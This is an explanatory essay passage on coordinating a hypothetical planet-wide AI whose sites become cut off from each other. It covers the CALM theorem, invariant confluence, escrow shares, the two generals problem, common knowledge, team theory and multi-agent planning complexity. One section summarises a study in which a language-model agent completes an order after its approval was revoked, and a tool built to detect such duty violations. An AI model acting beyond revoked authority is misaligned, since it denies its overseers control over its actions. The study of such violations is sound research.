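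He then compared three strategies in 900 sessions and repeated the comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.5, for 1,800 sessions in all. The first strategy had no protection. The second locked the data while an agent was working on it, which used up to 1.6 times as many tokens (units of text that a model processes) with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times as many with Claude. The third let agents work freely and checked before saving whether the data they had read was still current. It used about as many tokens as no protection, except on one kind of work, where it used roughly 8% more. A looser version of this check, which didn't cover agents that only read, missed 3% of cases in the sorting task.

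Khan also used three families of models to test a system that tracks dependencies between agents' work. Supervising agents withdrew their plans in 0%, 15.5% and 44.5% of sessions, depending on the family. In all 120 sessions with a withdrawn plan, the tracking system prevented other agents from building on it, while the unprotected system never did.

This is a preprint by one independent researcher. His proofs assume that a model always gives the same output for the same input, and he acknowledges that real models don't. The models date from 2024 and 2025, but I don't expect better models alone to fix the problem, because an agent that has read the old date will book the wrong flight however clever it is.

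Locks and checks both require access to the shared memory at the moment of writing. A site that is cut off lacks that access, so it can only act and merge its changes later. That works for a shared document or a log, but Khan gives emails and payments as examples of effects that no later merge can undo.

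## Which acts can be taken without asking the other sites

A cut-off site that refused every act it couldn't reverse would leave a lot of harmless work undone, but one that refused nothing would sooner or later spend resources that another site had already spent. Before a cable breaks, designers need to decide which acts the site can take alone, and database researchers have found two precise tests for this. By the CALM theorem, a site can draw a conclusion without asking the others if no later fact could overturn it. The test of invariant confluence is whether changes that each obey a rule still obey it after the sites merge them.

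### Conclusions that later facts can't overturn

*Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) compares two jobs that groups of machines do together. One is finding deadlocks, circles of tasks in which each waits for the next to release something. Each machine records the waiting it observes and passes the record on. Once any machine can trace a complete circle, it can announce a deadlock immediately, because no later report can break the circle.

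The machines also have to find garbage, meaning stored objects that the program can no longer reach. A machine that finds no path to an object can't safely delete it, because another machine may hold a link that leads to it. It can be sure the object is garbage only by checking with every other machine.

A deadlock is a path that exists, while garbage is the absence of a path, and new facts can only add paths. Hellerstein and Alvaro call a program P monotonic if, for any sets of facts S and T,

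S ⊆ T implies P(S) ⊆ P(T)

By the CALM theorem (short for "consistency as logical monotonicity"), a program has a consistent, coordination-free implementation if and only if it is monotonic. A program is monotonic if new facts can add to its conclusions but never remove any.

Suppose the AI wants to empty a reservoir into a valley. If the camera log at its Singapore site shows a hiker there at noon, Singapore can report that the valley was occupied at noon, and no message from the Virginia site will make that false. But if Singapore's log shows nobody, Singapore can't declare the valley empty, because Virginia may have a sighting that hasn't arrived. No site can therefore approve the release during a partition, though any site can find a reason to stop it.

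Consistency here means that the final output is the same whatever order the messages arrive in, a property called confluence. Unlike consistency in the CAP theorem, it allows reads to be out of date along the way. Hellerstein and Alvaro point out that monotonic programs can be consistent in this sense while also being available and tolerant to partitions.

Hellerstein proposed the theorem as a conjecture in 2010. Tom Ameloot and colleagues later proved it for machines that repeatedly take in a batch of facts, query everything they have stored, and send the results to other machines. If every query is monotonic, conclusions only accumulate, so the order in which facts arrive can't affect the final result. The converse is harder to prove, because nearly every shared job needs some messages, and the proof has to distinguish those that coordinate from those that only carry data. Ameloot's team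 counted a program as coordinating if it must send messages however the data is initially spread over the machines, even when one machine holds all of it. A garbage collector meets this definition, because a machine that holds every link must still ask the others whether they hold any more.

*A Preliminary Model of Coordination-free Consistency* (2025) proves both directions again for replicated objects, which makes the theorem easier to apply to data that sites merge, such as CRDTs. But the converse depends on the network. *A Datalog-based Computational Model for Coordination-free, Data-Parallel Systems* (2014) shows that it fails when machines work in synchronized rounds and broadcast their messages. Presumably this is because a machine that has received nothing by the end of a round can conclude that nothing was sent, which a cut-off site can't do.

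Whether a site must ask the others also depends on what the sites know about where data is stored. If every site knows that all sightings from the valley go only to Frankfurt, Frankfurt can declare the valley empty without asking anyone.

### Answers that become final when someone acts on them

*Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) extends the theorem to tasks with more than one correct answer. Its main example is an election with three voters and two candidates, where the first two ballots are split. A machine can report "no majority yet" immediately, because any later result builds on that report. If the report has to be final, the machine must close the polls first, because the third ballot could contradict it. Hellerstein calls this a commitment, an irrevocable decision that rules out an outcome and leaves no other outcome that includes it.

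Physical acts require final answers. Singapore can report that it has seen no hiker so far and revise the report later, but it can't undo the release of water after opening the floodgates.

When a task allows several answers, the test is whether any two of them can be extended to a permitted answer that includes both, even after more input arrives. Hellerstein calls this property lifted monotonicity and proves that it holds exactly when separate runs can always be reconciled. Two partial maps of a network pass the test because a map with all the routes from both is also a correct answer. Two opposite orderings of the same pair of payments fail because no single ordering can include both.

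He finds that tasks fail for a few recurring reasons. Some put independent events in order, as the sites' numbered list of handouts does. Some choose one of several competitors, as in electing a leader. Others exclude information that has not yet arrived, as Singapore would if it approved the release based on its own log.

A commitment doesn't always require coordination. A voter, for example, commits by casting a ballot, and can do so during a partition because nobody else may cast it. Sites only have to coordinate when two of them could make the same choice differently, so a designer can often avoid this by giving each choice a single owner.

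### Rules that survive a merge

Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014), in *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*, started from rules about the data, such as "no account may be negative". A set of operations is invariant confluent for a rule if merging never breaks it. Let D₁ and D₂ be any two states that sites can reach from a common starting state using those operations, without breaking rule I on the way. Then

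I(D₁ ⊔ D₂) must be true

where ⊔ again means merging.

If the rule is that at least one port must stay open, shutting ports fails the test. Virginia and a cut-off Singapore can each shut a different port without breaking the rule in their own copies, but the merged copy has both shut. Opening ports passes, because the merged copy has at least as many open ports as either original. Bailis and colleagues give similar examples from a payroll database. Deleting an employee can never break a rule that identity numbers are unique, but two deletions at different sites can break a rule that the database must contain at least one person.

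"Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems" (Bailis et al., 2014) proves that sites can keep a rule in every copy, answer every request and converge without coordinating if and only if their operations pass a test called invariant confluence. Operations pass if merging two copies that have diverged through them, each still obeying the rule, always produces a copy that obeys it too. Each site can then check its own changes and merge freely. If the operations fail the test, no system can do all of this, which the paper shows with a partition argument like the one in the CAP proof.

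Bailis and colleagues then tested 16 combinations of a common database rule and an operation, and found that ten were safe without coordination. Sites can safely raise a counter that has a minimum value without coordinating, but they can't safely lower it. They also can't let users pick particular identity numbers, because two users may pick the same one, but they can safely assign unused numbers if each site has its own range.

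"Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems" examines TPC-C, a standard benchmark that imitates a wholesaler's order system. Servers can keep ten of its twelve rules without coordinating, and the paper shows how to run the whole benchmark with no coordination between servers while a transaction is in progress. Its prototype handled over 12.7 million new orders a second on 200 servers, 25 times the previous result. Avoiding coordination would help even more over long distances. From measured network delays, the paper calculates that conflicting transactions could run at about 12 a second if Virginia and Oregon had to agree on each one, and at about two a second if eight Amazon regions did.

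The benchmark's score is encouraging, but the benchmark models an order system, which mostly adds records. A singleton that rationed drugs, water and fishing rights would more often need operations that a site can't safely perform without asking the others.

Hellerstein showed that invariant confluence is a case of lifted monotonicity. Both tests are limited to what the designers have written down. If nobody had recorded that a second dose of counter-agent would poison the city, dosing would pass either test and the sites would merge their records without any error.

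### Sharing out the 90 units before the cable breaks

Total handouts of the scarce drug must never exceed 90 units. Each handout lowers a counter that can't go below zero, so handing out units fails the test. If three isolated sites each relied on a ledger that showed 90 units, they could promise 270 between them.

Designers can replace this rule with three smaller ones, under which each site may hand out at most 30. If s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the amounts handed out, then

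s₁ + s₂ + s₃ ≤ 30 + 30 + 30 = 90

at every moment, whichever messages the network loses. Database engineers call this kind of reserved share escrow. It works for the same reason as the ranges of identity numbers, because no two sites can use the same unit. The sites do coordinate, but they do it once, beforehand.

Hellerstein gives an example of why a cap helps. A program watching a counter can't be certain that the count will never reach 10. If the counter is capped at 9, the program can rule that out immediately. Likewise, Virginia knows the most Singapore could take because of Singapore's cap, so it doesn't need to ask how much Singapore has taken.

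The disadvantage is that units may sit unused at one site while another runs short. A site with spare units can transfer them to a site it can reach. Frankfurt first subtracts 30 from its own share, then sends Virginia a numbered message that assigns it those 30. Virginia adds them only once, even if the message arrives twice. If the message is lost, Frankfurt sends it again, and until it arrives neither site can use the units. Only the two sites need to be connected, so a transfer can work even when no majority of sites is connected.

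The table covers a case where Singapore is cut off, Virginia and Frankfurt can still reach each other, and people ask Virginia for 60 units, Singapore for 50 and Frankfurt for none.

| Policy | Virginia gives | Singapore gives | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any site may use the whole stock | 60 | 50 | 110 | 20 units promised that don't exist |
| Majority vote on every handout | 60 | 0 | 60 | 30 units left, none for Singapore |
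| Fixed shares of 30 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 30 units idle in Frankfurt |
| Shares of 30, with transfers | 60 | 30 | 90 | none idle, 20 requests in Singapore unmet |

Escrow with transfers does best here only because the spare units happened to be on Virginia's side of the break. If Virginia had asked for 90 units and Singapore for none, the majority vote would have supplied all 90, but under escrow Virginia could not have used Singapore's 30.

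A destroyed site is a harder problem. If Singapore burns down, the others can't reclaim its share, because they don't know how many of the 30 units it had already given out. A deadline after which Singapore must stop giving out units wouldn't help, because the others still wouldn't know how many it gave out before then.

If the doses are in three warehouses, much of this happens automatically, since Virginia can't hand over a box that is in Singapore. Budgets and permits, such as a limit on the world's tuna catch, are harder because they exist only in the records.

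### An act allowed at most once

Permission to dose a city's water once is a stock of one unit, so the sites can't divide it into shares. Hellerstein discusses the similar case of two sites that give different employees the same identity number, and lists three remedies: reserve the numbers in advance, reject one of the new records, or weaken the rule against duplicates. All three can be adapted to the dose, but the AI has to reject an extra dose before it enters the water.

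*An act can be assigned to one site.* If only Frankfurt may dose Singapore's water, no partition can cause a second dose. But if poison appears while Frankfurt can't reach the waterworks, no site may act. The act should therefore be assigned to the site most likely to be able to reach the machinery, which here is Singapore. If that site is destroyed, another can't safely take over without finding out whether the first had already acted.

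The sites can require a majority vote to enter the dose in their numbered list, and the entry names the site that will give it. A minority then can't authorize a second dose, but it can't authorize a first one either, so a cut-off Singapore might have to leave poisoned water untreated although it has the antidote and controls the valves. The vote also doesn't ensure that the dose is given. If the chosen site crashes at about the time it was due to open the valve, the others can't tell from the list whether the valve was opened.

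One option is to let each site act alone and accept that the act may happen twice. This is right for an evacuation siren, because a second blast does far less harm than silence. It would be dangerous for an antidote that is poisonous in a double dose.

It may be possible to redesign the act so that it is safe to repeat. Repeating an order to add a dose of antidote is dangerous, but repeating an order to raise the antidote to a given concentration is safe if the waterworks has a reliable sensor and the first dose has time to mix. The waterworks could also keep its own record of doses and refuse a second one. This effectively moves the decision to the plant, and any site that can reach the plant can find out whether a dose has already been added, even if it can't reach the other sites. This is probably the best design available for irreversible acts on machinery, although someone has to protect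 the sensor and the record from attackers.

Compensating people for a broken promise may be easier than ensuring that every promise can be kept. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe shops that sell items without first checking the stock everywhere, then email an apology and a coupon if they have run out. A singleton's sites could promise delivery dates in the same way. Hospitals that had planned operations around a promised drug would be much harder to compensate.

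### How stale is too stale

In Yu and Vahdat's example, an airline needs more accurate data as a plane fills up. Their toolkit, TACT, lets a designer set the accuracy each kind of data needs and change it while the program is running. Gilbert and Lynch give the example of content that may be an hour out of date but not a day. A system with such a limit can keep working through a short partition but eventually has to stop in a long one.

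For the current plan, a suitable limit is how long a site may follow it without confirming it again. If Singapore may follow a plan for up to an hour after last confirming it, an 88-day blackout would leave it unable to act on the plan for more than 99.9% of that time. A 90-day limit would keep it working throughout, but it might then follow a cancelled plan for months.

For a stock, the limit should be a number of units, because the age of a ledger doesn't show how much the other sites have handed out since. Suppose each of the three sites may have handed out at most 5 units that the others haven't yet acknowledged. Singapore then knows that Virginia and Frankfurt have together handed out at most 10 units that don't appear in its ledger. It can give out a small amount without asking, as long as its ledger would still show at least 10 afterwards. When the stock is too low to leave that margin,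 the sites have to check with each other, as the airline does for its last few seats.

During a partition, each site can hand out at most 5 more units before it has to stop, so the unit limit acts as a small escrow. A larger limit lets a cut-off site hand out more but makes every site start checking earlier. With a limit of 20, the sites would have to start checking when 40 of the 90 units remained.

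### Dividing the AI by data, operation and region

No single policy would suit all the AI's work. Gilbert and Lynch describe an online shop that varies its policy by data and by operation, an advertising service that varies it by region, and other systems that vary it by function. In a system of the last kind, one program might rely on Chubby, a Google service that manages locks and stops if it loses a majority of its servers, and also on the Internet's directory of names, which answers from copies that may be out of date.

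A singleton could use different rules for different acts. Its site in Singapore might answer questions about the global plan from an old copy, need a majority of sites to change that plan, and run its own flood barrier without consulting the others. Gilbert and Lynch acknowledge that it isn't always clear what such a divided system guarantees as a whole.

Rules that span two parts of the data can still require sites to consult each other. Hellerstein describes a database in which each server owns some of the records and can order changes to them alone. But if two transactions both touch records on the same two servers, one server may put the first transaction ahead while the other puts the second ahead, so the servers have to agree on one order.

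The same problem arises if at least one of two ports must stay open, and Virginia controls the northern port and Singapore the southern. Each site can shut its own port, but it can't be sure the other is open without asking. If Virginia controls both, it can enforce the rule alone, and Singapore can't shut anything by mistake. Alternatively, each site could keep its port, and Virginia could promise never to shut the northern one without Singapore's consent. Singapore would then be free to shut the southern port at any time, even during a partition. So when dividing control among sites, it helps to consider which things are covered by the same rule, as well as which region they are in.

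When the sites must agree, they need to do so only once. Hellerstein shows that after a consensus log fixes the order of commands, the copies that carry them out need no locks of their own, because a longer log only adds to what they have already done. The log may also order commands that don't need ordering. If one command dispenses a painkiller and another an antibiotic, and no answer depends on which came first, the sites can carry them out in either order.

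### Why agreement afterwards doesn't undo the act

Suppose Virginia revokes approval for a drug shipment on the first day of a partition, and Singapore sends the shipment on the third. When the cable is working again, the sites merge their logs and all have the same record of both events, but the patients have already received the drug. Convergence only makes the records agree, so the sites have to use the CALM and confluence tests to rule out such an act before it happens.

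The merged log may also not show why Singapore shipped the drug. Singapore might not have received the revocation, or it might have ignored it. An AI deciding whether to trust Singapore again would need to know which.

In *Beyond Corrected Memory*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in groups of language-model agents that share a memory. (This Yu is not the one who wrote about airline seats.) In their leading example, an agent that buys supplies learns that its approval has been revoked and completes the order anyway. The order succeeds and the shared memory is correct, but the agent has broken its duty. They define execution consistency as whether agents fulfilled such duties, judged from the evidence that survives. The verdict can be that the agent broke the duty, that it didn't, or that the evidence is insufficient to tell.

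They built 450 pairs of runs from three sets of benchmark tasks. Both runs in a pair had the same task rule and raised the same question. Human annotators, working blind, found that in 398 of the pairs one run fulfilled its duty and the other violated it. The researchers then removed one kind of evidence from the records of each pair:

- whether the agent had received the information
- whether its action depended on that information
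- whether the agent had the authority to act
- whether it was allowed to use an older version
- whether a repair was still in effect at the deadline

In one pair, for example, both agents repaired a security setting, but in one run something later reversed the repair. Without the evidence about the deadline, the two records were identical.

Removing the evidence left 328 of the 398 pairs (82.4%) with identical records, up from four. Restoring it made 321 of those 328 pairs (97.9%) distinguishable again. No judge, not even a superintelligence, can give two different verdicts on identical records.

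Yu's team chose what to delete, so the 82.4% doesn't measure how often ordinary logs lack this evidence. To see whether violations occur naturally, they annotated 360 existing logs. They found violations in 43 and none in 288, and couldn't settle the other 29. In 29 of the 43 logs with violations, an agent had treated an unverified assumption as established. One of the three sources of logs contained only failed tasks, so these counts don't give a general rate either.

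The team also built CAVERT, a tool that uses language models to reconstruct the missing links from a log and then applies fixed rules. It agreed with the human labels on 87.1% of 720 runs, compared with 80.6% for a language model given the task rules and 78.9% for a purely rule-based checker. It was less reliable when evidence was missing. In the harshest test of this kind, CAVERT reported no violation in 25 of the 76 cases where the remaining evidence was insufficient to tell.

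CAVERT can also block an action before it takes effect and direct the agent to read the current data first. On one set of tasks with deliberate faults, agents using this guidance succeeded in 122 of 180 runs, compared with 89 when the rule-based checker controlled the same block. But Yu and colleagues note that the block can't stop actions that have already taken effect. Under their scheme, those need a separate remedy, and cancelling an order in time fulfils the duty to cancel but doesn't erase the earlier use of an old approval.

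The study didn't include network partitions, and under its definitions an agent misuses old information only if the newer version was already visible to it. Singapore never received the revocation, so it would have broken no duty, even though the drug would still be gone. CAVERT's remedy would help a cut-off site no more than Khan's locks and checks would.

Still, the results suggest that each site should log every act with the version label of the information behind it, which would take little effort. After the merge, the other sites could see that Singapore's shipment relied on data from before the revocation. The log would protect an honest site from suspicion, though it wouldn't expose one that lied about what it had received.

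The table applies these tests to decisions that a cut-off site might face.

| Decision | Can a cut-off site take it alone? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Log a reading or report a sighting | Yes | Later facts can't overturn it |
| Issue a new identity number | Yes, from its own range | No other site uses that range |
| Hand out a scarce drug | Yes, within its own share | The shares add up to no more than the stock |
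| Promise a delivery date | Yes, if it can compensate for a broken promise | An apology may cost less than waiting |
| Follow the last plan it received | Yes, until the plan is too old | The designers set the limit beforehand |
| Dose a city's water once | Only if the act belongs to that site, or the waterworks can refuse a second dose | Two sites could each act once |
| Shut a port when another must stay open | Only if it controls both ports, or the other port's owner has promised to keep it open | Two permitted closures can break the rule together |
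| Hand out more than its share | No, it needs a transfer from a site with units to spare | Another site may already have used the units |
| Declare a valley empty before flooding it | No, it needs word from every site that might hold a sighting | One late report would overturn the conclusion |
| Change the plan that all sites follow | No, it needs a majority | Two groups could choose different plans |
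| Revise the goal | No | Two revisions may contradict each other |

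## One goal, different information: how well separated sites can act together

Even if every site of the AI has the same goal and that goal never changes, separation makes the AI less effective, because its sites observe different parts of the world and sometimes have to act together before they can compare observations.

### Two generals who want the same victory

The computer scientist Jim Gray described the coordinated attack problem in 1978. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, used a version in which two divisions of an army are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if both attack at the same time, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals have no plan yet, and neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will. They can communicate only through a messenger, who takes an hour to cross the valley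 and may get lost or be captured. On this night he gets through every time.

Even so, the generals never attack. General A sends "attack at dawn", and B receives it. A doesn't know that it arrived, so A won't attack. B realizes this and sends an acknowledgement, but now B doesn't know whether that arrived. A can acknowledge the acknowledgement, and so on indefinitely.

A short proof covers every possible exchange of messages:

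1. If no message arrives, B doesn't know that A wants to attack, so they can't attack together.
2. Suppose that k delivered messages are never enough, but k + 1 are.
3. Whoever sent the last of the k + 1 messages attacks without knowing whether it arrived.
4. The generals only ever attack together, so the other general must attack even if the last message never arrives.
5. The last message therefore made no difference, and k messages were enough after all, which contradicts step 2.

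*A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory* (Halpern, 2018) describes the two generals as a team with identical preferences, playing against nature, which decides whether each message arrives. Two sites of one AI would be in the same position. Suppose Virginia and Singapore each control one of two linked power grids and have to switch both to a new frequency at the same moment, because a mismatch would wreck equipment at both ends. If they haven't agreed on a plan beforehand and the network can lose messages, no exchange of messages can guarantee a safe switch. Raft avoids this problem because a site that misses a decision can wait, whereas here both sites have to act.

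The generals can attack if they accept some risk. Suppose the network loses 1% of messages, each independently of the others. If Virginia sends three copies of the order and then switches its grid, Singapore misses all three about once in a million attempts. During a partition, however, the network loses every copy, so extra copies don't help. Halpern adds that messages often fail because of congestion, the probability of which is extremely hard to estimate.

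### When everyone knows that everyone knows

A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses proved that whenever the generals attack under a correct protocol, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. Each delivered message adds only one level of knowledge. After the first, B knows about the plan; after the second, A knows that B knows; and after the third, B knows that A knows that B knows. No finite number of deliveries can therefore make the plan common knowledge.

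Some tasks need fewer levels of knowledge about what others know. In a well-known puzzle, Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already knew. He asks whether either can tell if their own forehead is muddy, and both say no. When he asks again, both say yes. Alice has worked out that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and answered yes the first time. Without the announcement, or if the father had secretly made it to each child alone, they would have kept answering no. In the same way, if an AI sends a new plan to each site separately, every site knows the plan but can't be sure that the others do.

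Halpern and Moses then proved a more general theorem about networks that may lose messages. If two runs of such a system have the same starting states and clock readings, and no messages arrive before time t in one of them, then the same facts are common knowledge at time t in both. Messages therefore can't make anything common knowledge that would not have been so without them.

The proof removes messages one at a time, starting with the last to arrive. At least one site other than the receiver can't tell whether that message arrived. If a fact is common knowledge, every site knows that it is, so when any site can't tell two runs apart, the same facts are common knowledge in both. Removing the message therefore doesn't change what is common knowledge. Repeating the step leaves a run with no messages, which has the same common knowledge as the original run. The theorem also holds if every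 message eventually arrives but there is no limit on the delay.

A firm limit on delay isn't enough by itself to create common knowledge either. In an example from *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996), Alice sends Bob a message that arrives within a time ε but doesn't state when she sent it. Each further level of "Alice knows that Bob knows" takes another ε, so they never reach common knowledge, even if ε is a nanosecond. A shared clock solves this if the message states the time m at which Alice sent it. Both then know that it must have arrived by m + ε, and at that moment it becomes common knowledge. If no message between Virginia and Singapore ever took longer than 178 milliseconds, an order that Virginia sent and timestamped at noon would become common knowledge 178 milliseconds later.

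Clocks at different sites never match exactly, and when timing is even slightly uncertain, no new fact can strictly become common knowledge. Fagin and colleagues treat this as a paradox, since people and computers coordinate all the time. To resolve it, they suggest either measuring time coarsely enough that the differences disappear or requiring only that the sites act within a short time of each other. If each site's clock were wrong by up to 7 milliseconds, as Google's can be, the grids would switch at most 14 milliseconds apart.

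But this works only if delivery is guaranteed. If the network can lose messages, and the generals won't attack when no messages get through, they can't even guarantee that if one attacks, the other will *eventually* attack too.

### What the sites can arrange before they separate

The impossibility proof assumes that neither general attacks if no messages arrive. Halpern explains that this assumption rules out a trivial solution, in which the generals agree before they part to attack at dawn on Tuesday and so need no messenger. That solution is probably the most useful part of the theory for the designer of a planetary AI.

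Anything that would be common knowledge among the sites without communicating stays common knowledge when the cables fail. This includes information that designers put into the sites before connecting them, such as a goal text, a map of the world's ports or a rule for breaking ties. It also includes the time, if the sites share a clock. As Halpern and Moses put it, at 5 o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is 5 o'clock. If their original instructions are to switch the grids at noon on 1 March, the sites can do it together whatever happens to the network.

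A plan can also depend on an event, but only if each site can be sure that the other has noticed it. A broken link may not qualify, because if messages from Virginia to Singapore stop while those in the other direction still get through, Singapore notices and Virginia doesn't.

Halpern and Moses describe a protocol that lets two machines with perfectly synchronized clocks learn of a communication failure within one tick of each other. At every tick, each machine sends the other an "OK", but only if it has received every "OK" due so far. If one goes missing, the machine that was expecting it stops sending, and the other machine notices by the next tick.

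The sites can therefore use the loss of contact as the signal to start a plan they agreed on in advance. If Virginia and Singapore exchange an "OK" every second, they could switch to the fallback plan within about a second of each other. The plan might keep the northern port open and the southern port shut. Changing it later would need great care, because the change might reach only one site before contact is lost. A single lost "OK" would also trigger the plan, so the sites should send several copies each second and treat any one as enough.

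### Copies that predict each other

No list of contingencies will cover everything. A superintelligence might try to do without one by having each site work out what the others will do, and identical copies have an advantage at this. Halpern and Moses assume that each general follows a deterministic program, so his actions depend only on his history (his starting state, his clock and the messages he has sent and received). Two sites with the same program and the same history therefore act alike. Virginia can predict what Singapore would do with the information both had at noon by working out what it would do itself with that information.

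Running the same program makes it easy for copies to do the same thing and hard for them to do different things. If exactly one site should dose a reservoir, two copies with identical histories will either both dose it or both hold back. To act differently, each copy needs something unique, such as a name, and a rule that uses it, such as "Frankfurt doses". If the program chooses partly at random, copies can also fail to predict each other, unless they share the same random numbers.

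Sites with differently trained networks could look for focal points, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for options that stand out for reasons other than their payoff. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) investigates whether different language models can match each other's choices in this way without communicating. A written rule for breaking ties would be more reliable.

It is harder for sites to act together when they have different observations than when they run different programs. Suppose a storm will hit one of two ports, with equal probability. Virginia and Singapore each control half of a relief convoy, and the two halves are useful only at the same port. Each site has its own forecast, which is right 80% of the time, independently of the other's.

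If both sites follow their own forecasts, the whole convoy reaches the safe port 64% of the time and the stormy one 4% of the time, and it splits up the other 32%. If both ignore their forecasts and always choose the northern port, the convoy never splits, but it sails into the storm half the time. Suppose a whole convoy is worth 1 at the safe port and v at the stormy one, and a split convoy is worth nothing. Following the forecasts is then worth 0.64 + 0.04v on average, and the fixed rule is worth 0.5 + 0.5v, so the fixed rule is better if v is more than about 0.3. A site may therefore serve the shared goal best by ignoring good evidence, because the other site can't see it.

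Virginia could run a complete simulation of Singapore, but the simulation would need Singapore's forecast, which Virginia hasn't seen. Both sites can, however, use the information they share to calculate what each should do for every forecast it might receive. Because they use the same information and break ties in the same way, they arrive at the same pair of rules. Each site then knows the other's rule, but not which action it will produce.

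### When a message is worth sending

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed team theory, which studies such rules. In *Dynamic Team Theory of Stochastic Differential Decision Systems* (2013), a team is a group of decision makers with different information and a common payoff. *TeamGym* (2026) applies the theory to AI agents and breaks a team problem into a shared objective, an information structure (who knows what) and one policy for each decision maker.

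A small example shows how much can depend on the task. Site 1 sees a number x₁ and site 2 sees x₂. Each number is +1 or −1 with equal chance, independently of the other. Site 1 then chooses any number a₁, and site 2 chooses any number a₂. In the first task, both sites want to minimize the loss

(a₁ + a₂ − x₁ − x₂)²

Each site might control the power supply in one region, where demand has risen or fallen by one unit, and the total change in supply has to match the total change in demand. If each site changes its supply by the same amount as demand changed in its own region, the totals always match, and the sites don't need to exchange any messages.

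In the second task, the loss is

(a₁ + a₂ − x₁x₂)²

The total now has to be +1 if the two numbers match and −1 if they differ.

| x₁ | x₂ | Total needed in the first task | Total needed in the second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

Without messages, a₁ can depend only on x₁. Because x₁ has just two possible values, the formula a₁ = p + qx₁ covers every possible rule, for suitable numbers p and q. Likewise, a₂ = r + sx₂. The loss becomes

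(p + r + qx₁ + sx₂ − x₁x₂)²

Now expand the square and average over the four equally likely cases. Each of x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂ is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, and multiplying any two of them gives the third, so all the cross terms average to zero. The squares x₁², x₂² and (x₁x₂)² always equal 1. The expected loss is therefore

(p + r)² + q² + s² + 1

Its smallest value is 1, which the sites reach when q = s = 0 and p + r = 0, for example by both choosing 0. Each site's best rule ignores what it has seen. Choosing at random doesn't help, because it only mixes rules that each have an expected loss of at least 1.

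If site 1 sends the single bit x₁ to site 2, then site 1 can choose 0, site 2 can choose x₁x₂, and the loss is always 0. The same bit would not have reduced the loss in the first task. So designers can reduce the harm partitions do by giving sites tasks like the first, in which each site's best action depends only on what that site can see.

According to *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* (2026), Marschak and Radner also analysed delayed information. Suppose that in the second task there is a 10% chance that x₁ flips while the message is travelling. The value site 2 receives is then right 90% of the time, and its best choice is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times the received x₁ times x₂. The expected loss is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. If the chance of a flip is 50%, the message is useless and the loss returns to 1. In this task, at least, a site should act less strongly as its information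 gets older.

Sites can also communicate through their actions. If site 2 acts second and can see a₁, site 1 can set a₁ = x₁. Site 2 then sets a₂ = x₁x₂ − a₁, and the loss is 0 even though no message crossed the network. *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures* (2021) calls a team dynamic if one member's decisions affect what another member knows. In a long partition, Singapore might learn from arriving ships which port Virginia had shut.

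### Why planning for several sites is so hard

A singleton's designers might want to calculate the best rules for every site before any cable breaks. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013; journal version 2002) studied this problem in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, for agents that share one reward and act over a limited number of steps. Each agent sees only its own observations, and a single planner writes all their rules beforehand. They proved how hard it is to decide whether any set of rules earns at least a given total reward.

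For one agent that sees everything, a computer can solve the problem in polynomial time. For one agent with incomplete observations, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and the known exact methods take exponential time in the worst case. With two or more agents it is NEXP-complete, so no polynomial-time method exists, and in the worst case any method probably takes doubly exponential time, such as 2 raised to the power 2ⁿ for a problem of size n.

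The proof uses a puzzle about whether square tiles can cover an enormous board so that neighbouring tiles are compatible. Each of two agents sees the position of one randomly chosen square and names a tile for it, without knowing the other's square. They lose a point if the two tiles couldn't both belong to a correct covering. The agents are certain to avoid losing points only if their rules describe a correct covering of the whole board. Deciding whether such rules exist therefore also solves the puzzle.

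A single agent can work out its best action for each history separately. With two agents, Virginia's best action after one history depends on what Singapore would do after every history it might have had, and vice versa, so the planner has to consider complete sets of rules for both sites together. Bernstein and colleagues proved that with three or more agents who don't share their observations, the problem remains NEXP-complete even when those observations, put together, would reveal the state of the world exactly.

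Extra computing power therefore helps even a very capable planner very little in the worst case. If a plan for n steps takes 2 to the power 2ⁿ operations, six steps take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, seven take 3 × 10³⁸, and eight take 10⁷⁷. Each extra step squares the work, so a computer a million times faster couldn't go from six steps to seven in the same time. If the plan has no end date, no program can solve every case, because even the version with one agent is undecidable.

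The theorem concerns exact answers to the hardest cases, and many practical problems are much easier. The power-supply task above can be solved in one line. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) identified classes of problems ranging in difficulty from NEXP down to P, and gave two algorithms that find the best plans for useful classes in polynomial time. It also showed that allowing agents to communicate didn't change the worst-case difficulty of any class it considered, perhaps because the planner then has to decide what to send and when. A singleton would probably settle for good plans rather than optimal ones, and divide its work so that the sites depended on each other as little as possible.

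### Reaching agreement once the link returns

After a repair, the sites can merge their observation logs and recalculate. If they need only one answer, they may be able to exchange estimates instead. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two agents start with the same probabilities, update them correctly on what they learn, and have common knowledge of each other's current estimates, those estimates must be equal. As *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) recounts, John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis later showed that when the number of possible states of the world is finite, agents who keep announcing their updated estimates reach agreement after finitely many rounds.

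Critics of the theorem have mostly objected to its assumption that the parties start with the same probabilities, which is doubtful for people. The assumption is more plausible for copies of one AI, which had the same probabilities when they separated.

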